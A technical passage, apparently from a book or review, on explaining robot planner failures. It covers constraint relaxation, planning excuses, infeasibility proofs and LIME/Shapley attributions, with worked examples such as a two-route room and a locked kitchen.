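Often nobody can move the furniture or rebuild the robot, but a user may be able to drop a speed limit, accept a goal slightly short of the original, or give the planner more time. Researchers call this relaxing the problem. If the planner then succeeds, the user learns which rule, goal or setting blocked the plan.

### Dropping constraints

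Brandão and colleagues automated this for a trajectory optimiser. Their program solves the failed problem again with every subset of its constraints. With three constraints, such as reaching the target, avoiding collisions and staying under a speed limit, there are eight subsets. When a subset leaves out the target, the program includes the arm's distance from the target in the objective it minimises, so the arm still ends up as close to the target as the other constraints allow.

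The program then has to choose one result to report. It considers only trajectories without collisions, because the researchers count removing an obstacle as a change to the environment. Among those, it picks the one with the lowest value of

C[ξᵢ] − β|Hᵢ| + γD[ξᵢ],

where |Hᵢ| is the number of constraints kept, D is the remaining distance to the target, and β and γ are positive weights. A trajectory scores well if it has a low cost, keeps many constraints and ends near the target.

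Answers like the one for the water tap, which dropped the speed limit and moved the target 0.15 m, depend on the weights. Suppose the arm could get within 0.40 m of the tap with the speed limit in place, and ignore the cost C. The program picks the lower score. With β = 0.1 and γ = 1, dropping the limit scores −0.10 + 0.15 = 0.05 and keeping it scores −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20, so the program recommends dropping it. With β = 0.5, the scores are −0.35 and −0.60, so it recommends keeping the limit. One of the roboticists who rated the explanations asked whether users should see every possible relaxation instead of just one. Seeing them all would let users decide for themselves how much a speed limit matters.

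As with sets of obstacles, the number of runs grows quickly. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n constraints, so ten constraints need 1,024 runs.

An engineer can avoid most of these runs by dropping one constraint at a time, then two at a time, and stopping at the first success. With ten constraints, this takes at most 55 runs before the engineer has to try triples. The engineer can also drop all ten and then restore them one by one, leaving out any constraint whose return makes the planner fail. This takes ten further runs and ends with a set of dropped constraints that can't be made smaller by restoring any of them.

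That set may still not be the smallest. Suppose the planner would succeed without rule A, or without rules B and C together. If the engineer restores A first, the planner still succeeds, because B and C are both missing. Restoring either B or C then makes it fail, so the engineer reports both rules when dropping A alone would have been enough.

Both shortcuts rely on the fact that dropping a rule can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, because any path that obeys all the rules also obeys the remaining ones. But an optimiser can fail even after a rule is dropped, because the change can make it get stuck somewhere else. So if a run without the speed limit fails, the speed limit may still have blocked the original plan.

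It also helps to know which rules conflict. An irreducible infeasible set is a group of constraints that no plan can satisfy together, although a plan can satisfy the rest if any one of them is dropped. In the two-route room, "don't hit the cabinet" and "don't hit the bin" form such a set, given the robot's width and the walls. Listing both rules shows the user that dropping either one would make a plan possible, whereas a message that mentions only the cabinet shows just one of these options.

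### Restarting and waiting longer

If the planner missed an existing path, the fix is to change a setting. For an optimiser, Brandão and colleagues keep all the constraints and solve the problem again from random starting guesses until one succeeds or a fixed number of attempts runs out. A success proves that a path existed, and the program reports a starting guess that works.

If every attempt fails, the program returns "Unfeasible or hard problem", because an impossible problem and a hard one can both make every restart fail. Three of the roboticists said the planner should have used several starting guesses by default, so they saw more need for a better planner than for an explanation.

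In the time-limit experiment with the table, the simulated user asked a different question, why the planner had found one path and not another. The program reran the planner with a limit much larger than 10 seconds and stopped it once its current path was close enough to the user's, which gave the figure of 30 seconds.

The same method works for failures, but it can credit the extra time for a success that was due to luck, since a second run of 10 seconds might have succeeded too. Before blaming the time limit, an engineer should repeat the short run several times. If it sometimes succeeds, rerunning the planner is as good an answer as giving it more time.

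### Removing as few constraints as possible

In a cluttered room, every obstacle adds a constraint, and trying all subsets is hopeless. Hauser (2014) posed the search for the smallest set as the minimum constraint removal problem, which Brandão and colleagues cite as earlier work on explaining failure. For a path π from start to goal, let V(π) be the set of constraints that it violates anywhere along the way. The task is to

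minimise |V(π)| over all paths π from start to goal.

A minimum of zero means the original problem has a solution. In the two-route room, the minimum is one, and the cabinet and the bin tie because the count doesn't depend on how far each would have to move.

Each violated rule counts once, however often the path violates it, so ordinary shortest-path methods can miss the path that violates the fewest rules. Suppose a robot has to cross a lobby to reach its goal. It can enter the lobby by violating rule A alone, or by violating rules B and C. The only way on from the lobby violates B and C. A shortest-path method such as Dijkstra's keeps only the way in that violates the fewest rules, which is A, and its full path violates three. Entering through B and C gives a path that violates only two, because the way on from the lobby violates the same two rules.

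The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. We can see why in a corridor with ten doorways, each divided into several lanes. A coloured light curtain closes each lane, and switching off a colour opens every lane of that colour. Choosing the fewest colours that open at least one lane in every doorway is the set cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

Hauser approximates the continuous problem by sampling robot positions and joining neighbouring ones into a network. The program records which constraints each position and link violates, then searches the network for a path that violates few of them. A greedy search keeps only the smallest set of violations for each position, so it is fast but fails in the lobby example. An exact search also keeps larger sets, unless they contain a smaller set that leads to the same position. It would keep both {A}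 and {B, C} at the lobby and find the better answer, but the number of sets can grow exponentially.

Like joint optimisation, this search uses a model of the robot and the obstacles, so an outsider still has to check its answer with the closed planner.

### Excuses for a locked kitchen door

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) define an excuse as a small change to the planning task that would let the planner find a plan. In their introductory example, a household robot in the living room is told to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked and the planner finds no plan. Their interest came from a real household robot, whose vision system sometimes failed to detect an object that the goal required.

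An excuse may add objects to the starting situation or change facts about it, except facts that could themselves help to fulfil the goal. Without this exception, the simplest explanation for a robot's failure to reach the kitchen would be that it didn't start there.

A fuller version of the example shows why some excuses are better than others. The kitchen and the study are both locked, and each room's key is in the other. The robot only has to get into the kitchen.

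| Change to the starting situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The robot starts in the kitchen | Not an excuse, because it fulfils the goal directly |
| Both keys are in the living room | An excuse, but moving one key would be enough |
| The kitchen door is unlocked | Acceptable, but something else explains it |
| The study door is unlocked | Good |
| The robot is carrying the study key | Good |

Göbelbecker and colleagues call an excuse acceptable if no part of it would be enough on its own to make a plan possible. "The kitchen door is unlocked" is acceptable but unsatisfying, since the robot could unlock the door itself if it could get into the study for the key. Two other excuses are "the robot has the study key" and "the study is open". Having the key lets the robot open the study, and an open study lets it fetch the kitchen key and then collect the study key from the kitchen. Neither excuse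 is more basic, so both count as good. If the user assigns a penalty to each kind of change, the good excuse with the lowest penalty is called "perfect".

To find excuses, the researchers use an ordinary planner and edit its input. They add artificial actions that each change one starting fact, such as whether the study door is locked. The robot's first normal action sets a marker that disables all the artificial ones, so these changes can happen only before the robot starts acting. Each artificial action also carries a large penalty, so a planner that minimises the total penalty uses as few as it can. The artificial actions at the front of the resulting plan are the excuse. When the excuse involves something the robot could have changed itself, the program looks for what would have made that change possible. It repeats this search until it returns to an earlier answer or finds no new one.

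Someone with query access can do the same, provided the planner accepts edited problem files and takes costs into account. The explanation depends on how well the planner minimises cost. The researchers deleted facts and objects from standard benchmark tasks and gave the planner 30 minutes for each. On one heavily damaged logistics task, a fast setting found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second, while a setting that guarantees the lowest cost took 29 minutes to find one at 4.5. On a larger storage task, neither setting found an excuse for any damaged version. Computers have become much faster since 2010, but the fast setting can still produce an excuse with more changes than necessary.

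The robot's abilities can be at fault too. In *Building a connected graph for action reasoning*, Cui and Chen (2022) add "virtual actions" with very few preconditions and check which ones the planner uses. If the plan needs a virtual action for opening a door, the robot has no door-opening action of its own. If the robot can open doors but its key card is inside the locked room, their program finds and reports the circular dependency. They illustrate the method with a few case studies and don't measure how often it identifies the right cause.

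### Asking for a different plan

Excuses make at least one plan possible, but a user may also care what the plan does. The counterfactual scenarios of Gigante and colleagues include such requirements, written in a logic that can express conditions like "eventually" and "until". The driver's move to the depot was an existential scenario, which needs only one acceptable plan. A universal scenario is the smallest change after which every valid plan meets the requirement. For example, if the user wants every plan to return the truck to the depot after the last delivery, adding "truck at the depot" to the goal ensures this.

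Gigante and colleagues analyse both kinds of scenario for changes to the starting facts, the goal and the preconditions of actions, which makes six cases. Five are PSPACE-complete, as is classical planning. The memory needed to solve them grows moderately with the size of the problem, although the time may grow exponentially. For the sixth case, making every plan comply by changing preconditions, they prove only an upper limit on the difficulty, the class NEXP^NP, which probably contains much harder problems.

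The search can be slow even though the problem is in the same complexity class as planning. The procedure in their proof for starting facts tests each alternative starting situation in turn. With 50 yes-or-no facts and up to three changes, there are 20,876 situations, including the original. Testing them all at 2 seconds each takes more than 11 hours. The researchers leave efficient algorithms to future work, so for now the excuse method is more practical for changes to the starting facts.

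Users can also question a plan by adding a constraint. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) turns a question such as "why this action and not that one?" into a modified problem whose plans must follow the user's suggestion. The planner solves it, and the program compares the new plan with the original, for example by duration or number of actions. Users can require an action to happen before or after a certain time, less often, or not at all.

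Suppose someone unlocks the study and the robot makes a 60-second plan to fetch the kitchen key from there. The user asks why it doesn't go through the garden, so the program forbids the study and runs the planner again. If the new plan takes 95 seconds, the answer is that the garden route is 35 seconds slower. If it takes 50, the user's suggestion has led to a faster plan than the original. Sarwar's tool lets people test the same question on two different planners, which helps show whether an answer depends on the planner.

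### Explaining a simulator in the user's own words

All these methods for task planners need a list of named facts to edit. Some planners have only a simulator, which takes an internal state and an action and returns the next state or an error. The state may be an array of numbers with no entry for "door locked".

Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask the user to supply the concepts. The user provides examples for each concept, and a program learns from them to recognise whether the concept holds in a state. When the user's suggested plan fails at some action, the program lists the concepts that are absent at that point. It then samples other states in which the same action works. If a listed concept is absent in one of those states, the action doesn't require it, so the program crosses it off.

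Suppose the action "enter the kitchen" fails when the door is locked and the lights are off. If the robot can enter at another time with the lights off, the lights are not the reason. The locked door remains a possible reason as long as every successful entry happens with the door unlocked.

The program attaches a probability to its answer. In a simplified version of the calculation, let p be the probability, before any sampling, that the concept is required. Let q be the chance that the concept holds in a successful case even if it isn't required. After k successes, all with the concept present, the probability that it is required is

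p / (p + (1 − p)qᵏ).

With p = 0.5, q = 0.5 and five successes, this gives 97%. If the door is unlocked in 95% of the sampled states anyway, five successes give only 56%. The program therefore needs samples in which the concept is often absent, and it has to allow for mistakes in recognising concepts. If it crosses off every concept, the user's vocabulary doesn't contain the reason, and the user needs to supply more concepts.

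### When the planner finds nothing

A successful relaxation doesn't show that the original problem had no plan, and neither does a planner that returns nothing.

In classical task planning, a planner can determine whether any plan is possible by exploring every situation the robot could reach. There are finitely many, so if none fulfils the goal, no plan exists. But 100 yes-or-no facts allow about 10³⁰ combinations, so the planner may run out of time or memory before it can tell whether a plan exists.

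A sampling-based motion planner will almost certainly find a path eventually if one exists, but it can't prove that none exists, because there are infinitely many positions to try. Repeated failures can only make it unlikely that an easy-to-find path exists. The method in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* therefore divides the space of robot positions into cells and looks for obstacles that split the free cells into separate regions. If the start and the goal are in different regions, no path exists at that resolution.

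Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, look for a closed surface that surrounds either the start or the goal and consists entirely of positions in which the robot would collide. Let M(q) be a function that is zero on the surface, positive on one side and negative on the other. The surface separates the start from the goal if

M(q_start) · M(q_goal) < 0.

Any continuous movement between the two has to cross the surface M(q) = 0, where the robot hits something, so the surface proves that no path exists.

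For the round robot in the two-route room, this surface is a closed line on the floor plan. The robot has a radius of 0.30 m, so its centre can't come closer than that to any obstacle. The forbidden zones on the two sides overlap by 0.10 m in the 0.50 m gap beside the cabinet, and by 0.25 m in the 0.35 m gap beside the bin. A line can therefore run through the walls and across both gaps without leaving the forbidden zones. Pushing the cabinet back by 0.12 m opens a strip 2 cm wide between the zones there, so no such line exists.

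Li and Dantam build the surface while a sampling-based planner runs. They sort the planner's collision-free samples into two groups: those it can connect to one endpoint (the start or the goal) and all the others. A machine-learning classifier then draws a boundary between the groups. The program covers this boundary with a fine mesh and checks the mesh points for collisions. Any collision-free point goes back to the planner as a new sample, and the classifier draws a new boundary. Given long enough, the method returns either a path or a proof that none exists.

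On a desktop computer with a graphics card, the proofs took 8 to 22 seconds on average for two arms with five joints, and just under a minute for two arms with six. Failed planning runs are often cut off after 10 seconds, so a proof can take longer than the run it explains. But a person investigating a failure afterwards can wait a minute.

### What a proof needs to know

All of these proofs require more than query access to the planner. The program needs the robot's shape, how its joints move, the location of every obstacle, and a function that reports whether a given position causes a collision. Li and Dantam's method covers only geometric failures, so it can't prove that a robot is too heavy or too slow for a task. Its collision checks also represent the robot as a set of spheres, and the proof holds for that simplified shape.

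If the engineer's model is right, a proof of infeasibility shows that no plan was possible. If the same program finds a path where the manufacturer's planner failed, geometry alone doesn't explain the failure. The planner may have missed the path, or it may follow a rule the engineer doesn't know about, such as the 5 cm safety margin described earlier. If the program finds neither a path nor a proof in the time available, the engineer still doesn't know whether a plan was possible.

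A proof that no path exists doesn't automatically show which obstacles are responsible. In *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning*, Rath, Jindal and Thomas (2026) identify them with a program that calculates the distance from any position of the arm to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative if the two overlap. The program traces the surface where this distance is zero, tests whether the surface separates start and goal, and records which obstacle is nearest at each point. In their illustration, a two-jointed arm can't pass two round obstacles, and removing either one opens a path. In other scenes, the user may have to remove an obstacle and rerun the test several times, and may remove more obstacles than necessary.

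The tests took 3 to 7 seconds for arms with four joints and 82 to 261 seconds for arms with five. With six joints, the graphics card ran out of memory.

The answer also depends on how finely the program traces the surface. In one test with a coarser setting, it missed a narrow passage and wrongly reported that no path existed. Rath and colleagues ran their main experiments only on scenes they believed were infeasible, so the results don't measure how often such false reports occur. They believed this because a sampling-based planner had searched each scene for 30 minutes without finding a path. That gives strong reason to suspect that no path exists, but a failed search is the kind of evidence the method is meant to improve on.

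A proof that no route exists can account for rules as well as physical obstacles. Li, Siva and colleagues (2023), in *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, consider a hospital robot that must keep its distance from people so that its microphones and cameras don't record private conversations or treatment. They treat a privacy region around each person as an obstacle. When no route remains, the robot shows the user a map with a closed line that separates it from its goal. If the line runs through a privacy region, the user can see that the privacy rule, rather than a physical obstacle, may have blocked the robot.

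The privacy rule may not be the only obstacle, because a wall might close the same passage. The user can check by removing the privacy regions and planning again. If the planner finds a path, the rule made the difference, but if it proves that there is still no path, the robot couldn't have reached the goal even without the rule. Li and colleagues tested their system only in a simulated medical environment.

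### Problems that mix decisions and continuous change

A delivery robot that must choose between a lift and a ramp while its battery drains faces a hybrid planning problem, which combines separate choices with quantities that change continuously. Whether a plan exists is undecidable for hybrid problems in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Sarwar points out that when a planner fails, it's unclear whether the problem has no plan or is one the planner can't decide.

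Sarwar narrows the question by using bounded reachability analysis, which examines everything the system could do up to a fixed limit and allows a small numerical tolerance. It might show, for example, that the robot can't reach the ward in ten actions or fewer, but that wouldn't rule out a plan with eleven.

Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, find where a plan fails by first identifying waypoints that every plan would have to pass through. They look for the longest sequence of steps that the candidate routes have in common. Suppose the robot could go from its dock through the hall, lift and corridor to the ward, or from the dock through the kitchen, hall and lift to the ward. Both routes contain the dock, hall, lift and ward in that order. The program then checks these waypoints in order. If the battery lasts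 as far as the hall but not the lift, the program reports the lift as the earliest waypoint that the robot can't reach.

The user learns from this where to look, but not that the battery is the problem. Another part of Sarwar's thesis covers how to find the cause by searching for an irreducible infeasible set among the conditions along a route. For this robot, the set might consist of the battery's starting charge, the charge used per metre and the distance to the lift. The user could then charge the battery for longer or move the dock closer.

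## Which parts of the input did the failure depend on?

A battery charge and a dock position are easy to check, but planners often take much larger inputs, such as a laser scan with 180 distances or a map with thousands of cells. To find out which parts mattered, an engineer can remove or alter some of the input, run the planner again and score each part by its effect on the result. Researchers call these scores attributions.

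The quickest version changes one part of the input at a time. It needs one run per part, plus one on the original input, but it misses parts that matter only in combination, like obstacles 1 and 3 in the simulated car example. Two widely used methods, LIME and Shapley values, avoid this by varying several parts at once.

### Fitting a simple model to the planner's answers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain programs that classify texts and images. It produces a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to another program's answers and read in its place. For a planner that has failed, it could work like this:

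1. The engineer divides the input into N parts that a person would recognise, such as pieces of furniture.
2. The program removes a random selection of parts and runs the planner on what remains. It repeats this many times. For each altered scene r, it records which parts are missing (rᵢ = 1 if part i is gone and 0 if it is in place) and the planner's result f(r), for example 1 for success.
3. It gives each altered scene a weight π(r) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the real scene and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.
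4. It fits a linear model g(r) = w₀ + w₁r₁ + … + w_N r_N by choosing the w's that minimise the sum of π(r)·[f(r) − g(r)]² over all the scenes.

The score wᵢ estimates how much removing part i raises the chance of success near the real scene. Ribeiro and colleagues count the parts that are present instead of those that are missing, which only reverses the signs of the scores. They also limit how many parts can have nonzero scores, so that a person can understand the result.

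LIME explained a fast classifier in under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 samples. Running a planner 5,000 times at 2 seconds per run would take 2 hours and 47 minutes. LIME's samples are random, so two explanations of the same failure can differ. For this reason, *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times on each case. Repeating 5,000 planner runs 20 times would take more than two days. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys dozens of variants of the method, some of which aim to make its results more stable.

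Ribeiro and colleagues note that a linear model may not describe a program well if the program's behaviour is highly non-linear near the input. They suggest measuring how closely the model reproduces the sampled answers and showing the user this figure. It gives a rough estimate of the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what produced the output.

### Averaging over every order of removal

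Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are parts of the input. Let v(S) be the planner's result after the program has removed the set of parts S. The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S.

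The first bracket is the share of all removal orders in which exactly the parts in S are removed before part i. The second is the change in the result when part i is removed after those parts. The Shapley value is therefore the average effect of removing part i over every order of removal.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue for this particular average in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They prove that, among all methods that give each part one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the total equals the program's actual output; a part that is absent from the input scores zero; and if the program changes so that a part's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination, that part's score does not fall.

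They also show that a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values if a scene with k of its N parts removed has the weight

(N − 1) / [ C(N, k) · k · (N − k) ],

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of N. With ten parts, a scene with one part missing has a weight of 0.1, and a scene with five missing has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite when nothing or everything is missing, which forces the model to match the planner exactly in those two scenes. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee this match.

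Computing exact Shapley values requires running the planner on every combination of the N parts, which takes 2ᴺ runs. The values can be estimated with fewer runs by drawing L random orders of the parts. For each order, the program starts with the full scene and removes one part at a time, which takes N + 1 runs, or L(N + 1) in total. The table uses L = 128.

| Parts | Runs for exact values | Runs for 128 sampled orders |
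|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 384 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,408 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,688 |

Sampling therefore saves no time for a room with ten objects or fewer. With twenty objects and 2 seconds a run, it reduces the time from about 24 days to 90 minutes. It also introduces some error. With 128 orders, an estimate is typically off by about 0.04 when the true value is 0.5.

Two runs of a sampling-based planner can differ by chance, and the program may also wrongly attribute that difference to the part of the input it removed. An engineer can reduce this error by repeating each run, or by fixing the planner's random seed if the interface allows it.

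### "Move either" and "move both" can have the same scores

In the two-route room, removing either the cabinet or the bin opens a path. In a single corridor that contains both objects, opening a path requires removing both. The table shows the planner's result in each case, with 1 for success.

| Removed | Two routes, one obstacle in each | One route, both obstacles in it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
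| Cabinet | 1 | 0 |
| Bin | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If a linear model weights all four cases equally, the cabinet's score is the average result without the cabinet minus the average result with it. This is (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 in the two-route room and (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5 in the single corridor. The bin also scores 0.5 in both.

Both objects have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both rooms. In the room with two routes, the object removed first gets all the credit, because the planner succeeds as soon as it is gone. In the room with one route, the object removed last gets all the credit. Each object is removed first in half of the orders and last in the other half.

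A user who reads "cabinet 0.5, bin 0.5" can't tell whether to move one object or two. The counterfactual search over object positions answers this by returning "move the cabinet 0.10 m" for the two-route room and "move the cabinet 0.10 m and the bin 0.25 m" for the corridor.

Larger rooms have the same problem. Suppose a shelf blocks one of two routes, and a cart and a plant each block the other. The planner succeeds if the shelf is removed, or if both the cart and the plant are removed. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the shelf and 1/6 each for the cart and the plant.

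Now suppose there is only one route. The shelf stands across it, and further on the route splits around a pillar, with the cart on one side and the plant on the other. Clearing the route requires removing the shelf and either the cart or the plant. The values are again 2/3 for the shelf and 1/6 each for the cart and the plant, because swapping "either" and "both" has the same effect as reversing each order of removal, which doesn't change an average over all orders.

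The linear model's constant w₀ differs between the rooms, at 0.25 for the two-route room and −0.25 for the corridor, but a picture that colours each object by its score leaves the constant out. The model is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases in both rooms, so the user can learn from its accuracy that it fits badly, but not which room it describes.

LIME's distance weights can separate the two rooms. If D is the number of missing objects and σ = 1, both objects score about 0.94 in the two-route room and 0.06 in the corridor. However, the corridor scores make both obstacles look almost irrelevant, although no path exists until both are removed. A larger σ moves all four scores back towards 0.5, so readers need to know σ to interpret them.

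A better remedy is to calculate one more number for each pair of objects:

v(both) − v(cabinet) − v(bin) + v(nothing).

For the two-route room, this interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the second removal adds nothing to the first. For the corridor, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the removals work only together. Computing the interaction between two objects requires no extra runs, but twenty objects form 190 pairs, and each pair's interaction may depend on which other objects are present.

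### Colouring the obstacles around a moving robot

A local planner steers a robot along a route chosen by a global planner and adjusts the path to avoid unexpected obstacles. Halilović and Lindner applied LIME to a local planner in 2022 and evaluated the explanations' run time, quality and robustness. Halilovic describes this work in *Explainable Robot Navigation* (2025) as the start of a longer project on explaining robots' movements.

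In *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN*, Halilović and Krivić (2024) used a TIAGo service robot with a local planner called TEB. TEB optimises the robot's path as it drives to save time and avoid obstacles, as its developers explain in TU Dortmund's *Timed Elastic Band Online Trajektorienoptimierung*.

TEB's input includes a costmap, a small map of the obstacles near the robot. The explanation program cuts the obstacles on this map into segments, replaces random selections of segments with free space and runs TEB on each altered map. It then measures how far the new local path deviates from the global route. This distance can reveal small effects that a record of success or failure would not. After fitting the linear model, the program colours a segment green if its presence increases the deviation and red if its presence reduces it.

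In one test, a bin suddenly blocked the doorway the robot was heading for, so the robot went through another one. The program coloured a nearby box green and the bin a stronger green. The robot would have followed its original route if the bin had not been there, and would have made a smaller detour if only the box had been missing.

In another test, a chair blocked the doorway, and the robot stopped and turned on the spot. The program coloured the chair green and the wall red. Halilović and Krivić explain that without the wall, TEB could have found a connected path, though it would have left the global route. Removing either the chair or the wall would therefore have given the robot a way forward. They have opposite colours because the score measures deviation, not success. An engineer who wants to know why the robot stopped should score whether TEB returns a usable path.

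LIME's run time grew in proportion to the number of altered maps, and running TEB took up most of it. TEB makes a new plan every 0.2 seconds, so LIME was too slow to explain every plan as the robot drove, even with few altered maps. Halilović and Krivić excluded sampling-based planners because of their random variation.

To speed up the explanations, Halilović and Krivić trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 240 costmaps, each paired with the coloured picture that LIME had made from it. In a GAN, one neural network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real examples. The trained network drew a new picture in 0.25 seconds on average. Halilović and Krivić judged the pictures by eye and found some blurred colours and a few minor wall segments in the wrong colour, but the main obstacles still stood out.

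However, the network predicts the picture LIME would probably have produced, based on its training examples, without running the planner on altered maps, so it may miss unusual behaviour in a new scene. The researchers didn't test it systematically in complex environments, and they note that it may need separate training for each new type of robot. Its fast pictures may be good enough for someone watching the robot drive, but someone investigating a failure afterwards has time to use the slower method, which tests the planner itself.

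Other researchers also attach scores to whole objects, because people recognise objects more easily than rows of sensor readings. de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) display a neural network's attributions in virtual reality by highlighting objects around the robot. Halilovic's later work adds a database of what people and robots can do with each object, so a robot can ask someone to move a chair instead of only showing it as a coloured segment.

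### Scoring cameras and instructions over time

A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into a robot's movements. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses Shapley values to find out which of the model's inputs matter at each stage of a task.

They tested OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The model has four input channels: a camera facing the scene, a camera on the wrist, the robot's measurements of its own position, and the instruction. Their program splits a successful run into phases wherever the arm's movements change markedly, and counts each channel in each phase as one part. Half of the tasks had five phases and therefore 20 parts.

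To remove a part, the program replaces that channel during that phase, for example with an average image or an empty instruction. It then reruns the whole task and records whether the robot succeeds. It has to start from the beginning because a mistake in the first phase changes the camera images in the second. The program samples 128 orders of the parts, which takes 2,688 runs for a task with 20 parts.

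Nobody knows the true Shapley values for the robot, so Kim and Park first tested the sampling method on three small artificial problems where they could calculate the exact values from every combination. With 128 orders, the average error stayed below 0.03, and the estimated ranking had a correlation above 0.89 with the true one. These tests validate the calculation but not the choice of replacement images.

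In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important channel changed at least once between phases. In one group, for example, the wrist camera mattered most at the beginning, and measurements of the robot's own position mattered more later.

Kim and Park then replaced the one to five highest-ranked parts and measured how much success the robot lost. Their method scored 0.810 on this test, compared with 0.278 for a random ranking. A ranking based on how much each replacement changed the robot's immediate movement scored 0.670, so running each task to the end improved the ranking. Replacing one part at a time scored 0.780, which was not clearly worse than the full method. An engineer who only wants to know which inputs the robot needs may therefore be able to use this simpler method, which takes far fewer runs.

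The one-at-a-time ranking did much worse in the reverse test, which keeps only the highest-ranked parts and replaces everything else. It scored 0.017, compared with 0.104 for the Shapley method. Both scores are low because the robot rarely succeeds with so little information.

Kim and Park also measure interactions between phases, using an average of the formula for pairs. For pairs with a negative interaction, the later part raised the success rate by an average of 0.025 when the earlier part was intact and 0.082 when the program had replaced it, so the later information partly made up for what the robot had missed.

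All of these results come from runs that originally succeeded, and the researchers leave failures to future work. Investigators can't reuse the method unchanged on a failed run, because blanking out a camera will rarely turn failure into success, so most scores would be zero. They would have to replace a suspect input with a better one, which is similar to the methods that swap whole components.

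### Scenes the planner would never meet

Removing part of an input can produce one that never occurs in practice, such as a room with a missing wall or a photograph with a grey patch where the chair was. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) calls this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem". A neural network learns from realistic inputs, so its outputs for very different ones may reveal little about how it normally works.

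Suppose a neural planner fails because of a chair, and the program covers the chair with a grey patch. If the network treats the patch as another obstacle, the planner fails again and the chair scores zero, even though removing the chair from the room would have prevented the failure.

Tests that delete the highest-ranked parts don't remove this doubt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Hooker and colleagues showing that an attribution can appear faithful only because the network performs poorly on unrealistic inputs. This also applies to Kim and Park's test, which used the same average images to produce and check the rankings.

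The objection has less force for classical planners. A* hasn't learned from examples, so if an engineer removes a wall from its map, it solves the new problem as reliably as any other. The altered map can still be wrong about the real room. The robot's scanner may not have measured the space behind a chair, so replacing the chair with free space is a guess. A segment may also cover only half of the chair, so removing it leaves the other half on the map.

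Kim and Park respond to the objection by repeating their analysis with grey images, blurred images and random noise as replacements. The rankings had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 with one another, and the three most important parts overlapped by 86% to 93%. The sizes of the scores varied more, so Kim and Park rely mainly on the rankings. The agreement is reassuring, but all four replacements are unrealistic and could mislead the network in the same way.

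Another option is to keep the altered inputs close to real ones. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) adds random noise to the inputs of a neural network that controls a radar, scaled to how much those inputs varied in use. Because it changes each number independently, it can still combine values that never occur together. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a version of LIME that uses a GAN to generate realistic samples, and another approach that accounts for how similar each altered input is to real data.

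*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a generator of realistic inputs is another model that someone has to validate. The generator can also shift credit to the wrong object. If a table has always stood next to the chair in the training data, a realistic generator may remove both, and the table will share the credit even if the planner ignores it.

The choice of segments causes some of these difficulties. *Opening the Black Box without Gradients*, from the Indian Institute of Science, presents DAX, a method that doesn't cut the input into segments beforehand. Using only the closed model's outputs, DAX trains one network to imitate the model near the input and another to mark the regions that the model's decision depends on. The paper tests DAX on images and sounds, so its value for robots is unknown.

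### Drawing obstacles instead of changing numbers

In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) avoid many unrealistic inputs by changing objects instead of individual sensor readings. Their robot, a small TurtleBot3, uses lidar, which measures distances with a laser, to record 180 distances around itself. A neural network turns these distances and the position of the goal directly into a forward speed and a turning speed. Neighbouring laser beams usually hit the same object, so changing each distance separately would produce readings that look like noise.

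The user chooses a range of speeds and asks what would have made the robot move that way. An evolutionary algorithm then places imaginary circles and rectangles around the robot. Six numbers describe each shape: one for its type, three for its position and orientation, and two for its size. The program calculates which laser beams would hit each shape and runs the network on the new distances. An arrangement of shapes loses points if the resulting speeds fall outside the chosen range. The user can also choose to penalize arrangements whose distances differ greatly from the original ones.

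The search uses 100 candidates per round for up to 100 rounds. This is practical with a fast neural network, but with a planner that takes 2 seconds per run, 10,000 runs would take more than five and a half hours.

Remman and Lekkas compared their method with DiCE, a general program for finding counterfactuals. They used both to find changes to the input that would make the robot reverse when it had walls on either side and its goal straight ahead. DiCE produced scattered readings that didn't resemble a room, while their method produced a recognisable scene. They acknowledge that the comparison may favour their method, which they designed for lidar.

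They asked the same question in a real room without obstacles and generated ten answers in about 205 seconds. All four examples they show have an obstacle directly in front of the robot. When they put a cardboard box in a similar place, the robot did begin by reversing.

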